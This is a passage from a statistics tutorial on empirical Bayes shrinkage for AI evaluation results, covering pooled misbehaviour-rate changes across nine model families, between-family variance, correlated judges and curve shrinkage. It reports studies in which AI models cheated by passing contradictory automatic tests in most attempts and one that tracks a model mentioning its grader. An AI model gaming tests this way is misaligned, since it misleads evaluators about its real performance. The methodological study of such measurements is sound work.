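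It starts by giving each family the weight w = 1/s². The nine weights add up to 1.215, and the weighted average change, ȳ_w, is −0.71 points. The next step is to measure how much the families differ from that average, relative to their standard errors:

Q = Σw(y − ȳ_w)² = 29.63.

If all nine families had the same true change, Q would average k − 1 = 8 and would reach 29.63 only about once in 4,000 datasets. Real differences between families raise its expected value to

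(k − 1) + τ²C, where C = Σw − Σw²/Σw = 1.215 − 1.027/1.215 = 0.370.

Setting this equal to the observed Q gives

τ² = (29.63 − 8)/0.370 = 58.5,

so τ is about 7.6 points.

To estimate μ, the analyst now weights each family by 1/(s² + τ²), because a family's result differs from μ through both sampling error and real variation between families. The weights sum to 0.0950 and give an average change of +1.5 points, with a standard error of 1/√0.0950 = 3.2. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +8, so the data show no clear trend across the industry.

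Grok's shrinkage factor is 35.9/(35.9 + 58.5) = 0.38, and its estimated change is

1.5 + 0.62 × (22.8 − 1.5) = 14.7 points.

The table gives results for all nine families, in percentage points. The measured changes and intervals come from Li and colleagues, and the last three columns from the calculation above.

| Family | Measured change | 95% interval | Standard error | B | Shrunken change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
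| Grok | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 | 6.0 | 0.38 | +14.7 |
| GPT | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 | 5.4 | 0.34 | +10.4 |
| Qwen (small) | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 | 8.4 | 0.55 | +2.9 |
| Kimi K2 | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 | 6.7 | 0.43 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | −1.3 |
| GLM | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 | 7.5 | 0.49 | −2.0 |
| Minimax M | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 | 4.3 | 0.24 | −4.7 |
| Qwen (large) | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 | 8.1 | 0.53 | −2.4 |
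| Gemini Pro | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 | 7.2 | 0.47 | −5.5 |

Minimax and the large Qwen model had almost the same measured fall. After shrinkage, Minimax's fall is about twice the Qwen model's, because Minimax's standard error is about half as large.

A family's behavior can change substantially even when its shrunken change is small. GLM's estimated fall in misbehavior rate is only 2.0 points, but the average severity of its runs fell from 1.96 to 0.92 on the five-point scale, and the 95% interval for that fall excludes zero. The misbehavior rate changes only when runs cross the threshold of 3, so a fall in a run's score from 2 to 0 doesn't affect it.

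These estimates are for the particular models that Li and colleagues tested. The changes in a developer's training tendency (the average over all the models its training method could produce) are probably smaller, because part of the true difference between two models comes from luck in training. If that luck has a standard deviation of ω in each version, it contributes 2ω² to τ². With the earlier illustrative ω of 5 points, luck would account for 50 of the 58.5 in τ², and the estimated change in Grok's training tendency would be only about 3 points. With an ω of 3.44 points, as in Chang and colleagues' small models, the estimated change would be about 9 points.

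### How well can nine families determine τ?

The shrunken estimates depend on τ, and the DerSimonian–Laird value may be too low. Veroniki and colleagues cite evidence that the method can underestimate τ, particularly when τ is large. They prefer an older method, which Paule and Mandel described in *Consensus Values and Weighting Factors* (1982) for combining measurements from different laboratories, such as five laboratories' figures for the heat needed to vaporise cadmium.

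Paule and Mandel include τ² in the weights from the start:

Q(τ²) = Σ(y_i − μ̂)²/(s_i² + τ²),

where μ̂ is the average calculated with the same weights. They then look for the τ² that makes Q equal to k − 1. For the nine families, a τ² of 58.5 gives a Q of 10.5, so the changes still vary more than the model expects. Q falls to 8 when τ² is about 88, which makes τ about 9.4 points. Grok's estimate rises from 14.7 to 16.6.

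The same function gives an interval for τ. *Confidence intervals for the between-study variance in random-effects meta-analysis* explains that, at the true τ², Q follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Nine families give eight degrees of freedom, so Q has a 95% chance of falling between 2.18 and 17.53. Q equals 2.18 when τ² is about 423 and 17.53 when τ² is about 21, so the 95% interval for τ runs from about 4.6 to 20.6 points.

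| Value of τ | Grok | GPT | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one common change) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 4.6 (lower limit) | +9.2 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| 7.6 (DerSimonian–Laird) | +14.7 | +10.4 | −5.5 |
| 9.4 (Paule–Mandel) | +16.6 | +11.5 | −6.8 |
| 20.6 (upper limit) | +21.1 | +14.0 | −10.4 |
| No shrinkage | +22.8 | +14.9 | −11.8 |

Grok's estimate could therefore be anywhere from about +9 to +21, even before allowing for sampling error in Grok's own result. Reporting only +14.7 makes the method look far more precise than it is.

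If τ were known to be 7.6, the standard error of Grok's shrunken change would be 4.9 points, including the uncertainty in μ, and its 95% interval would run from about +5 to +24. The textbook chapter gives an approximate correction for estimating B from few series. The correction assumes equal standard errors and a known average, so it only roughly fits this case. For Grok, it raises the standard error to about 6.8 and widens the interval to about +1 to +28.

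The evidence that Grok's misbehavior rate rose is fairly robust, because a 95% interval for its change stays just above zero even at the lower limit for τ. GPT's interval includes zero at that limit, but not at either estimate of τ. The evidence that Gemini Pro's rate fell was inconclusive even before shrinkage.

Intervals for τ are often wide. In a worked example in *Methods for calculating confidence and credible intervals for the residual between-study variance*, the estimated variance is 0.049, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.156, so the upper limit is almost nine times the lower one. For the nine model families, the upper limit for τ² is about 20 times the lower one.

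Gene studies can estimate τ much more precisely. The three experimental datasets that Opgen-Rhein and Strimmer analysed had between 4,608 and 12,626 genes. If 10,000 independent genes had the same mix of sampling error and real variation as these model families, the 95% interval for τ would run only from about 7.5 to 7.8 points. If the model were correct, the data would then determine each gene's shrinkage factor almost exactly.

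With thousands of genes, an analyst can also check the shape of the prior. For example, many genes might not change at all while a few change a lot, and a single normal curve would describe that pattern badly. With nine results, the analyst can't distinguish that pattern from a normal distribution with much confidence.

With only nine families, one can also largely determine the prior. Without Grok, Q falls to 13.9 with seven degrees of freedom, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ falls from 7.6 to 4.6, and the Paule–Mandel estimate falls from 9.4 to 5.7. Estimating the prior from the other eight families with the DerSimonian–Laird method would shrink Grok's change to about +8. The usual calculation includes Grok in its own prior, which, according to the textbook chapter, makes the estimate for Grok more accurate when the model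 holds. Still, the gap between +8 and +14.7 shows how little can be learned from nine families about typical changes.

Paule and Mandel gave a similar warning for laboratories. Their simplest examples use two sets of measurements, but they advise against using only two in practice because the estimated spread is very uncertain.

### Rates near zero look too precise

*Complete pooling* assumes that all families have the same true change, so τ is zero and each family's weight is 1/s². Claude Opus then gets 83% of the total weight (1.01/1.215). The pooled change is −0.7 points with a standard error of 0.9, which looks like strong evidence that almost nothing has changed.

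Claude Opus gets this weight because its rates are near zero. The older version misbehaved in one run and the newer one in none, so the bootstrap had little variation to resample. This provides very little evidence about how other developers' models changed.

Claude Opus's weight is also fragile. Calculating the standard error directly from the single failure gives 1.2 points rather than 1.0, because the bootstrap interval is lopsided and dividing its width by 3.92 is only approximate. If the newer version had misbehaved once more in 80 runs, in a different scenario, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points and the family's share of the weight would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points, to about 61%.

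Partial pooling reduces the problem by adding τ² = 58.5 to every variance, which cuts Claude Opus's share of the weight to 18%. But the DerSimonian–Laird method still uses the original weights to estimate τ. Leaving out Claude Opus raises that estimate from 7.6 to 10.9 points and Grok's shrunken change to about +18. The Paule–Mandel estimate rises only from 9.4 to 10.2, which is a good reason to prefer that method when one family's rate is close to zero.

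The normal model has another problem with such families, because it assumes that a family's standard error is unrelated to its true change. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, examines what happens when this assumption fails. In Chen's main example, economists estimate the chance that a poor child from a given neighbourhood will become relatively rich. Neighbourhoods with few poor Black children have noisier estimates for these children, and also tend to offer them better chances. Ordinary shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates towards the overall average, which is too low for these neighbourhoods. For a few measures, choosing neighbourhoods by their shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing them by the raw ones.

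Chen's alternative, CLOSE, lets the prior's average and spread vary with the standard error. In simulations based on 15 measures of economic mobility, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures.

The AI data have the same kind of dependence. A model that misbehaves in 1.3% of runs can't improve by more than 1.3 points, while one that misbehaves in 56% of runs could improve by much more. Yet the fitted prior, with an average of +1.5 and a spread of 7.6, gives Claude Opus a 36% chance of a fall larger than 1.3 points. This mistake has little effect on Claude Opus's estimate because its standard error is small, but it would have more effect for a family with a low rate and fewer runs. CLOSE would be hard to use here, since nine families are too few to estimate how both the average and the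 spread depend on the standard error.

Changing the scale is more practical, and Efron and Morris did this before shrinking the batting averages. They replaced each average p, based on n attempts, with √n × arcsin(2p − 1), whose standard error is close to 1 whatever p is. With 45 attempts, they found this accurate to within 4% for rates between 15% and 85%.

For the model families, it is simpler to leave out √n. The change in arcsin(2p − 1) then has a standard error of about √(2/80) = 0.158 for every family, if we ignore the pairing and the two wordings of each scenario. The rises for Grok and GPT become almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.45. Since the standard errors are now equal, we can use the James–Stein formula directly. S is 0.58, which gives

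B = (9 − 3) × 0.025/0.58 = 0.26.

Applied to the older versions' measured rates, the shrunken changes give rises of about 17 points for Grok and 10.5 for GPT. These are close to the Paule–Mandel results, so the conclusion for those two families doesn't depend much on the scale.

The scale matters much more for Claude Opus. Its change from one failure to none becomes −0.22, almost as large as Gemini Pro's fall of 11.8 points, which becomes −0.24. The formula has no sound basis at these rates, which are far below the range that Efron and Morris checked. On the log-odds scale, the standard error for a rare behavior is large, so Claude Opus would have almost no influence. Depending on the scale, one family can therefore dominate the average or barely affect it.

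Veroniki and colleagues warn that weighting by 1/s² biases the estimated spread when events are rare, and they point to methods that model the counts directly. For AI evaluations, such a method would model each version's failure count as binomial and place the normal prior on the change in log-odds. A count of zero would then need no special adjustment. The prior would still have to be estimated from few families, and correlated runs of the same scenario would still need separate treatment.

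### Shared scenarios and judges

The calculations above also treat the nine errors as independent, but all nine families faced the same 40 scenarios. Suppose newer models generally behave worse than their predecessors when they have to meet a budget. If the benchmark happens to contain many budget scenarios, all nine measured changes will be too high. The bootstrap intervals allow for this within each family, but they don't show how the errors in different families are related.

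If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ and every standard error is s, the measured changes have an expected variance around their average of

τ² + (1 − ρ)s².

An analyst who assumes independence subtracts s² instead of (1 − ρ)s², so the estimate of τ² is too low by ρs² and the changes shrink too much. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for these data, so we use 0.3 as an illustration. The average squared standard error of the nine families is about 42, so this ρ would raise the estimate of τ from 7.6 to about 8.4 points. The effect on the average change is larger because correlated errors don't cancel. The standard error of that average would rise from about 3.3 to 4.9 points, if we treat all nine families' standard errors as equal for simplicity.

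*Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) shows that correlated errors can make existing empirical Bayes methods fail. It proposes a correction based on how correlated errors are distributed across very many measurements, so it suits data on thousands of genes but is unlikely to help with nine model families.

The judges also link the results. All four are tested models themselves, the newer versions in the GPT, Grok, Claude Opus and Gemini Pro families. To prevent favouritism, Li and colleagues ignored a model's judgements of its own runs, so these four models had three judges each, while their predecessors apparently had all four.

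The difference affects the two largest rises. Three of GPT-5.5's 80 runs and three of Grok 4.20's 78 valid runs count as misbehavior only because Li and colleagues excluded the model's own judgement. With all four judges for both versions, GPT's measured rise would be about 11 points instead of 14.9, and Grok's about 19 instead of 22.8. Those lower figures may not be more accurate, because GPT and Grok judged themselves more leniently than the other judges did. A fairer comparison would use the same three outside judges for both versions of each family.

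Li and colleagues have released the agents' runs and the judges' scores, so other researchers could make that comparison. They could also estimate the correlations by repeatedly drawing a random set of scenarios and recalculating all nine changes from each set. Thousands of draws would give a 9 × 9 table of variances and covariances to use in place of nine separate standard errors.

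## Shrink whole curves when there are enough rounds

The nine model families had two versions each, so a single number described each family's change. A behaviour measured at ten or more training checkpoints gives a curve, and a single number would lose most of the information in it. An analyst can still shrink the curve, but towards a simple shape instead of a number.

The most useful shapes are a flat line (no change) and a straight line (steady change). Shrinking towards a flat line keeps the average level of the series and reduces its ups and downs. Shrinking towards a straight line also keeps the slope, and reduces only departures from the line. The result can range from a curve through every measurement, with no shrinkage, to the best-fitting line of the chosen kind, with full shrinkage. The analyst uses the other series to decide how much to shrink. If most of them stay close to the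 simple shape, a wiggle in one series is probably noise.

### Earlier methods for genes

The order of the time points is useful even when there are only four. *An improved empirical bayes approach to estimating differential gene expression* (Aryee, Gutiérrez-Pabello and colleagues, 2009) uses this order without fitting a curve. Its method, BETR, compares two models of how a gene differs between two groups. In one, the difference is zero at every time. In the other, the differences are random but correlated between times, and BETR uses all the genes to help estimate the correlations. A small difference that lasts therefore counts for more than scattered differences of the same size.

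Aryee and colleagues simulated 2,000 genes at four time points and made 100 of them differ between the groups. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the unchanged genes, BETR found 65% of the genes whose differences lasted three or four time points. Limma found 62%, while Tai and Speed's statistic and a curve-fitting program called EDGE each found 56%. BETR had no advantage when a difference appeared at only one time point, so it would help little in finding a behaviour that spikes at one checkpoint.

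*tigaR* (Miok, Wilting and colleagues, 2014) fits each gene with a spline, a smooth curve made of pieces that meet at points called knots. One variance per gene controls how much its spline can bend. The method starts with almost flat splines and lets them bend more only if the data for all the genes support it.

Miok and colleagues tested tigaR on four cell lines sampled eight times as they became more like cervical cancer. When they split the data in half and analysed each half separately, tigaR and another Bayesian method, BATS, gave much more consistent lists of genes than the three other methods. tigaR also appeared to miss the fewest changing genes, but Miok and colleagues had to use the genes found by all four main methods as the true answers. Even with eight time points, they used only two knots after balancing fit against complexity, so the curves were simple.

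Some series change abruptly. *An empirical Bayes change-point model for transcriptome time-course data* (Tian, Cheng and Wei, 2021) tests whether and when a gene's expression changes, while controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Tian, Cheng and Wei proved that if the model is right and there is enough data, their procedure finds as many changes as possible at a given false discovery rate. A change-point model might suit AI releases better than a smooth curve if a developer changes training methods between two versions.

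Analysts can also choose a curve with a fixed formula and share information about just one of its parameters. Kappenberg and Rahnenführer (2023), in *Information sharing in high-dimensional gene expression data for improved parameter estimation*, did this for cells exposed to increasing concentrations of a drug, valproic acid. They described each gene's response by an S-shaped curve,

f(x) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(b(log x − log e))),

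where c and d are the two levels between which expression moves, b controls the steepness, and e is the concentration that produces half the full effect. They shrank only log e, using the normal model from the nine-family example. Kaplan's experiment with growing shares of harmful medical advice has a similar design, with the share of harmful advice in place of the concentration.

Kappenberg and Rahnenführer simulated 1,000 datasets from curves fitted to real genes, and compared the squared error in log e with and without shrinkage for 6,891 genes. The error was clearly lower with shrinkage for 2,281 genes and clearly higher for 1,042. It was similar for 166, and negligible either way for the other 3,402. Shrinkage helped most when the curve was shallow. It did most harm when e was very large, often beyond the highest concentration tested, because it pulled these values towards the average.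 Replacing the normal prior with a more flexible mixture of five normal distributions didn't prevent this. With that prior, estimates improved for 2,113 genes and got worse for 1,353.

### Functional adaptive shrinkage

*Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* (Zhang, Carbonetto and Stephens, 2026) develops a more general method, functional adaptive shrinkage (FASH). For each series, FASH needs only an estimate and its standard error in each round, so an evaluator could apply it to published figures. It assumes that the errors are normal and independent between rounds.

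The analyst first sets a baseline shape by choosing a *differential operator* L, a rule for taking derivatives. The baseline consists of every curve f for which Lf = 0. If L takes the first derivative, these are the flat lines, whose slope is zero everywhere, and if L takes the second, they are all the straight lines.

Real curves may depart from the baseline, so FASH gives them the prior

Lf = σξ,

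where ξ is random noise and σ sets how far the curve tends to depart. For a flat baseline, this makes f a random walk. Over a gap of length h, the curve moves by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance σ²h. Longer gaps allow larger changes, so the method can handle unevenly spaced rounds. For a straight-line baseline, the slope follows a random walk instead. In both cases, σ = 0 means that the series stays exactly on the baseline.

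A single σ would treat all the series as equally changeable. FASH instead uses a mixture, with a grid of values from σ₀ = 0 upwards and a weight π_k for each value. The weight π₀ is the estimated share of series that follow the baseline exactly. To find the weights, FASH calculates ℓ_ik, the probability density of series i's measurements if its departure is σ_k, and then maximizes

Σ_i log(Σ_k π_k ℓ_ik)

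over all the series together. This is where the series borrow strength. If most of them look flat, π₀ comes out large, and FASH then needs stronger evidence to conclude that any one series has changed.

With the weights fixed, the probability that series i has departure σ_k, given its data, is

π_k ℓ_ik / Σ_m π_m ℓ_im.

For k = 0, this is the *local false discovery rate*, the probability that the series hasn't departed from the baseline at all. The estimated curve is an average of the curves for each σ_k, weighted by these probabilities. If two series have equal standard errors, the one that fits the baseline better therefore shrinks further towards it.

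Suppose a model misbehaves in 20%, 24%, 28%, 32%, 36% and 40% of runs at six evenly spaced checkpoints, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. To keep the calculation short, we assume that the underlying rate either stays constant or follows a random walk with a σ of 5 points per round. We also assume that the estimate of π₀ from the other series is 80%.

The *Bayes factor* is the probability density of the data if the series changes, divided by the density if it doesn't. Here it is about 16, and the prior odds of a change are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the odds after seeing the data are about 4 to 1. That leaves a 20% chance of no change. The estimated curve rises from about 24% to 36%, instead of 20% to 40%.

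Suppose the same six rates came in the order 32%, 20%, 40%, 28%, 36%, 24%. The Bayes factor drops to 0.9, the chance of no change rises to 82%, and the estimated curve stays within 1 point of 30%. A standard test that ignores order gives both series the same p-value, 0.048.

The choice of baseline depends on the question. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the effect of a genetic variant on the gene FZD6 clearly changed over time, so FASH hardly shrank the estimated effect towards a flat line. But it shrank the estimate strongly towards a straight line that could slope, because a steady increase fit the data well.

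With a straight-line baseline, FASH doesn't shrink the slopes, because it treats all slopes as equally plausible beforehand. A series that rises by 4 points per round keeps that slope however flat the other series are. An analyst who wants each slope estimate to draw on the other series has to shrink the slopes in a separate step.

### Estimate the unchanged share cautiously

The results can depend heavily on π₀. The steadily rising series in the example would have a 4% chance of being unchanged if 41% of all series were unchanged, and a 47% chance if 93.6% were.

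These two values of π₀ come from a log that Stephens Lab (2025) published of an early run of FASH on about a million series. The first estimate of π₀ was 41%, which the lab called "way too small to be realistic", suggesting that the model of changing series was probably wrong. Another 14% of the weight went to series that typically move by only 0.007 units a day, which would be very hard to distinguish from unchanged ones. An adjustment raised π₀ to 93.6% and cut the number of significant results from 50,027 to 10,290.

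The adjustment uses a simple property of Bayes factors. Write p₀ for the density of the data y if a series is unchanged, and p₁ for the density if it changes. The average Bayes factor over unchanged series is

∫ [p₁(y)/p₀(y)] p₀(y) dy = ∫ p₁(y) dy = 1.

The average is 1 even if p₁ poorly describes how series really change, because p₀ cancels and any probability density integrates to 1. But p₀ has to be right, or the density that generated the unchanged data wouldn't cancel with the one in the denominator.

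FASH ranks the series by Bayes factor and collects them, starting from the smallest, until the average of their Bayes factors is slightly more than 1. The share of series collected becomes the new π₀.

This estimate is cautious. Suppose the collection leaves out ten unchanged series because their Bayes factors are too high. The remaining unchanged series then have an average below 1, so the collection can reach an average of 1 only by including changed series. Each of those has a lower Bayes factor than any of the ten left out, so at least ten are needed to make up the difference. The collection is therefore at least as large as the true number of unchanged series. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds as the number of unchanged series grows large.

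They also tested the adjustment on simulated sets of 1,000 series with 16 time points each, where between 50% and 95% were unchanged. The original estimate of π₀ was often too low, especially with a flat baseline, while the adjusted estimate was consistently above the true value. When 20% of the series changed, FASH still found more than 80% of them at a 5% false discovery rate. The adjustment reduced the share FASH found by at most about 5%.

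A software guide from Stephens Lab includes a smaller example with 100 simulated series, 50 of them unchanged. The estimate of π₀ was 53% before the adjustment and 60% after it. With a local false discovery rate cutoff of 1%, FASH then identified 40 of the 50 changing series and made no false discoveries. The method can therefore work with far fewer series than a gene study provides, at least when there are 16 rounds and the data fit the model. With only 20 or 30 series, a single large Bayes factor could dominate the average, and there would be little reason to rely on the proof.

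For evaluations, the no-change model is the part most likely to be wrong, because it requires accurate standard errors as well as a flat true curve. If an evaluator counts repeated runs of the same scenarios as independent, or changes the judge halfway through, the scores for unchanged behaviours will vary more than the standard errors imply. The Bayes factors for these behaviours will then tend to average more than 1, and the adjusted π₀ may still be too low.

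### A million series over 16 days

Zhang and colleagues applied FASH to data that Strober and colleagues published in 2019. Strober's team grew 19 stem cell lines, each from a different person, and measured gene expression every day for 16 days as the cells turned into heart muscle. They wanted to know how inherited differences in DNA affect gene expression and whether these effects change as the cells develop.

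Each series pairs one gene with one nearby genetic variant, a position where people's DNA differs. On each day, a regression estimates how much the gene's expression changes with each copy of the variant. There are 1,009,173 gene-variant pairs from 6,362 genes, each with 16 estimates and their standard errors.

| Analysis | Pairs with a changing effect | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, linear model | 5,404 | 550 |
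| Original, quadratic model | 6,824 | 693 |
| FASH, flat baseline | 9,205 | 1,177 |

All three analyses had a target false discovery rate of 5%. Some of the effects FASH found stayed steady for several days and then strengthened suddenly around day 5 or day 10. Neither a straight line nor a curve with a single bend describes this pattern well.

Zhang and colleagues caution that flexible curves may not explain the whole difference. They enlarged the standard errors to allow for the small number of cell lines, which the original analysis hadn't done. With this correction, an effect 4 standard errors from zero would usually be only about 3.2 standard errors from zero. They also estimated the false discovery rate from the fitted model, whereas Strober and colleagues estimated it by shuffling the data. These differences in method may partly explain why many of the original discoveries didn't reappear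 in the new analysis. Nobody knows which effects truly change, so the comparison can't show which list is more accurate.

A 5% false discovery rate is also an average over the whole list, so a list with thousands of near-certain discoveries can include doubtful ones and still meet it. Some of the pairs FASH reported had more than a 10% chance of being unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore generally prefer to judge each series by its own probability of being unchanged, and an evaluator with a few important behaviours should do the same.

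With a straight-line baseline, FASH found only 44 clearly nonlinear pairs, in nine genes. Without the adjustment to π₀, it would have found 159 pairs in 37 genes. Many of the other 9,000 or so changes could also be nonlinear, because noise in data from 19 cell lines could hide their bends. Even with 16 rounds, detecting a change is much easier than establishing its shape.

Researchers can also use FASH to answer questions about the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues drew 3,000 plausible curves for each pair to look for variants that raise a gene's expression at one stage and lower it at another. They found 984 such pairs in 250 genes, far more than 44, because a straight line that crosses zero also counts. An evaluator could use the same approach to estimate the chance that a failure rate exceeded some limit at any point during training, including between the tested checkpoints.

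### How many rounds a curve needs

Zhang and colleagues say that two or three time points are probably too few for FASH to be useful. The mathematics supports this for two rounds. If the baseline is flat, FASH only shrinks a single difference towards zero, which simpler methods can do. If the baseline is a straight line, every series fits the line perfectly, so the Bayes factor is always 1 and the data provide no evidence about curvature.

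The next table shows what more rounds add. A bend is how far the middle of a curve lies from the straight line joining its ends. The last column gives the bend that would be 1.96 standard errors from zero, assuming that the curve is a parabola, the rounds are evenly spaced over a fixed period, and each score has a standard error of 5 points.

| Rounds | Independent departures from a flat line | Independent departures from a straight line | Bend needed |
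|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Not measurable |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 points |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 points |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 points |
| 16 | 15 | 14 | 7 points |

The size of the bend needed falls slowly as rounds are added, so the main benefit of extra rounds is revealing more kinds of shape. With 16 rounds, but not with three, an analyst can tell a gradual bend from one unusual version, because a gradual bend raises or lowers many neighbouring scores.

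There is no fixed minimum number of rounds for fitting a curve. BETR worked with four time points because it didn't fit one, and tigaR could fit only simple curves with eight time points. For an evaluation, six rounds might be enough to estimate a simple curve if many similar series help determine how smooth it should be, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Dense training checkpoints are the best candidates for shrinking whole curves. Anthropic's six points on how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader are near the lower limit for this, but a developer could save and test more checkpoints. Each would then need fewer runs, because neighbouring checkpoints provide information about each other. If a behaviour typically changes by one standard error between checkpoints, 80 runs at a checkpoint in the middle of a long series are about as informative as 180 runs analysed alone. If it typically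 changes by four standard errors, those 80 runs are only about as informative as 90 analysed alone.

These figures assume the random-walk model is right. A sudden jump at one checkpoint would violate it, and smoothing would make the jump look smaller and more gradual than it was. The evaluator should therefore plot the raw scores alongside the curve. The curve also describes only one training run, and another might follow a different path.

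A few releases usually support only a difference or a straight line. Releases also vary for reasons unrelated to a trend, and FASH would treat this variation as part of the curve unless the analyst added its variance, ω², to each squared standard error. With the illustrative ω of 5 points, a bend over three releases would have to be about 17 points to stand out. Unlimited runs of each version would lower that threshold only to 12 points.

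With three or four releases, it is therefore better to fit a slope to each series and shrink the slopes towards their average, using the same formula as for the nine families. The analyst can still plot the scores to look for an obvious bend, but shouldn't expect data from the other series to reveal a curve's shape when there are so few rounds.

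## Choose which measurements may share information

Shrinkage improves an estimate only if the other series are relevant to it. The nine-family calculation pulled GPT's rise towards an average that included Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, which assumes that those families are relevant to GPT. An analyst could instead pool rule-breaking in GPT with other behaviours of the same model, or pool the 40 scenarios with one another. Each choice suits a different question, and a small dataset often can't show which is best.

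### A practical test of exchangeability

Series are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change what the analyst expects of them before seeing the data. Their true values don't have to be equal or independent.

A practical way to check whether series may share information is to hide one result and ask whether you would accept the others as evidence about it. In Li and colleagues' data, the rates for the eight families other than Grok each changed by less than 15 points. Someone who hadn't seen Grok's result would probably expect a similar change, so the test supports pooling. Grok's measured rise of 22.8 points is then surprising, but an analyst who stops pooling after every surprise will shrink only the results that needed little shrinkage.

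Any information you would want about the hidden series before predicting it belongs in the statistical model. This might include who developed the AI model, how large it is, or whether the developer trained it to avoid this behaviour. The analyst can use this information to group the series, or include it as a *covariate*, a known quantity that helps predict the result.

### Behaviours, families or items

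| Pool over | Usual number | What the series share | What pooling can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours of one model | Several dozen | One training run | Estimates for behaviours with few runs |
| Model families, for one behaviour | Six to nine | Scenarios and judges | Each family's change |
| Items in one test of one model | 40 to several thousand | One model and one behaviour | Estimates for single items |

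One model has many behaviours, but they often fail the test. A model that becomes more cautious refuses more harmful requests, as it should, but also refuses more harmless ones. If both behaviours are scored so that higher is worse, one score falls as the other rises, and their average is a poor reference value for either. Behaviours also start at different rates, and each one's starting rate limits how far it can fall.

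Pooling families avoids these problems because every series measures the same behaviour in the same way. But there are few families, and their developers train them differently. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much family matters. They gave 44 model versions from six families the same 20 programming tasks, each under three levels of pressure. In every task, one of five automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass all five only by cheating. The models cheated in 64% of the 2,640 attempts.

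The model version explained 44% of the variance in cheating, compared with 5% for the task and the pressure. Family accounted for 31% of the variation between versions, but six families would account for about 12% by chance alone, so the true share is probably nearer 20%. Other versions in a family are therefore some evidence about a new one, but most of the variation between versions is within families.

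Pooling items has a more limited use. If every item has the same number of runs, each item's estimate moves the same fraction B towards the average ȳ, and the average of the new estimates is

(1/N)Σ[(1 − B)y_i + Bȳ] = ȳ.

Pooling items can help an evaluator find the scenarios in which behaviour changed, but it leaves the overall score the same and does little to improve the estimate of the overall trend.

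### Correlated series count for less

The change in behaviour i of one model is m + d_i, where m is a shift shared by all its behaviours and d_i is specific to behaviour i. If m varies a lot between models, the changes in one model's behaviours are good evidence about each other but poor evidence about what usually happens in other models, because they all contain the same m.

Suppose there are k series and each pair has a correlation of ρ. Their average is as precise as the average of

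k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent series. This is the *effective number* of series, and the formula is the same as the earlier one for groups of similar prompts.

| Number of series | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 56 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of series never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. If luck in training shifts each of 20 behaviours with a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, their average still has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 if the shifts were independent. Adding another 20 behaviours with the same correlation would hardly reduce it.

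The estimated spread between series can also become less reliable. Suppose the 20 behaviours form four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within groups and none between them. The average and the spread are then estimated from the equivalent of only about five or six independent values, fewer than the nine that already left τ very uncertain.

AI models' scores on different subjects can be very highly correlated. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,272 models on 56 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found a median correlation of 0.916 between two subjects. At that correlation, 56 subjects give about as much information about how well models do in general as 1.1 independent subjects would. These correlations are between score levels across models of very different sizes, so score changes between successive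 versions of a model may be less correlated.

The number of models can be misleading in the same way. Only about 2% of the 4,272 came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest were community variants, mostly built from a small set of closely related models. In Ozer and colleagues' data, the 31% figure implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two versions of one family, so the 44 versions provide about as much information about the overall average as 16 independent ones.

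A simple precaution is to average within each family before averaging across families. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how models respond to advice, compares this with giving every version equal weight. In Ozer and colleagues' sample, Claude's ten versions would get 23% of the weight in an average over versions but 17% in an average over families. Neither average makes the sample representative, since researchers don't choose model families at random.

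### Give each series a better reference value

When series aren't exchangeable as they stand, they may become so once the analyst accounts for the known differences. The normal model then becomes

θ_i ~ N(x_iβ, τ²),

where x_i is the covariate (or a list of covariates, including a constant) and β is its estimated effect. Each series shrinks towards its own predicted value x_iβ, and τ now measures how much the true values vary around those predictions.

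Release date is a natural covariate for levels of misbehaviour. Ozer and colleagues found that the odds of cheating fell by 71% with each later year of release. If one version's expected rate is 64%, a version released a year later has an expected rate of roughly 34%. Shrinking both towards one overall average would make the newer version look worse than it should.

An analyst might suspect that the developer's country matters for the nine families. The next table compares the earlier estimates with those obtained by treating the four American families (Grok, GPT, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus) and the five Chinese ones as separate groups. All figures are changes in percentage points, and the spreads come from the DerSimonian–Laird formula.

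| Family | Measured | One group | Two groups, τ = 7.6 in both | Two groups, separate τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | +22.8 | +14.7 | +16.4 | +19.6 |
| GPT | +14.9 | +10.4 | +11.9 | +13.5 |
| Gemini Pro | −11.8 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −7.2 |
| Qwen (small) | +4.5 | +2.9 | +0.4 | −3.8 |
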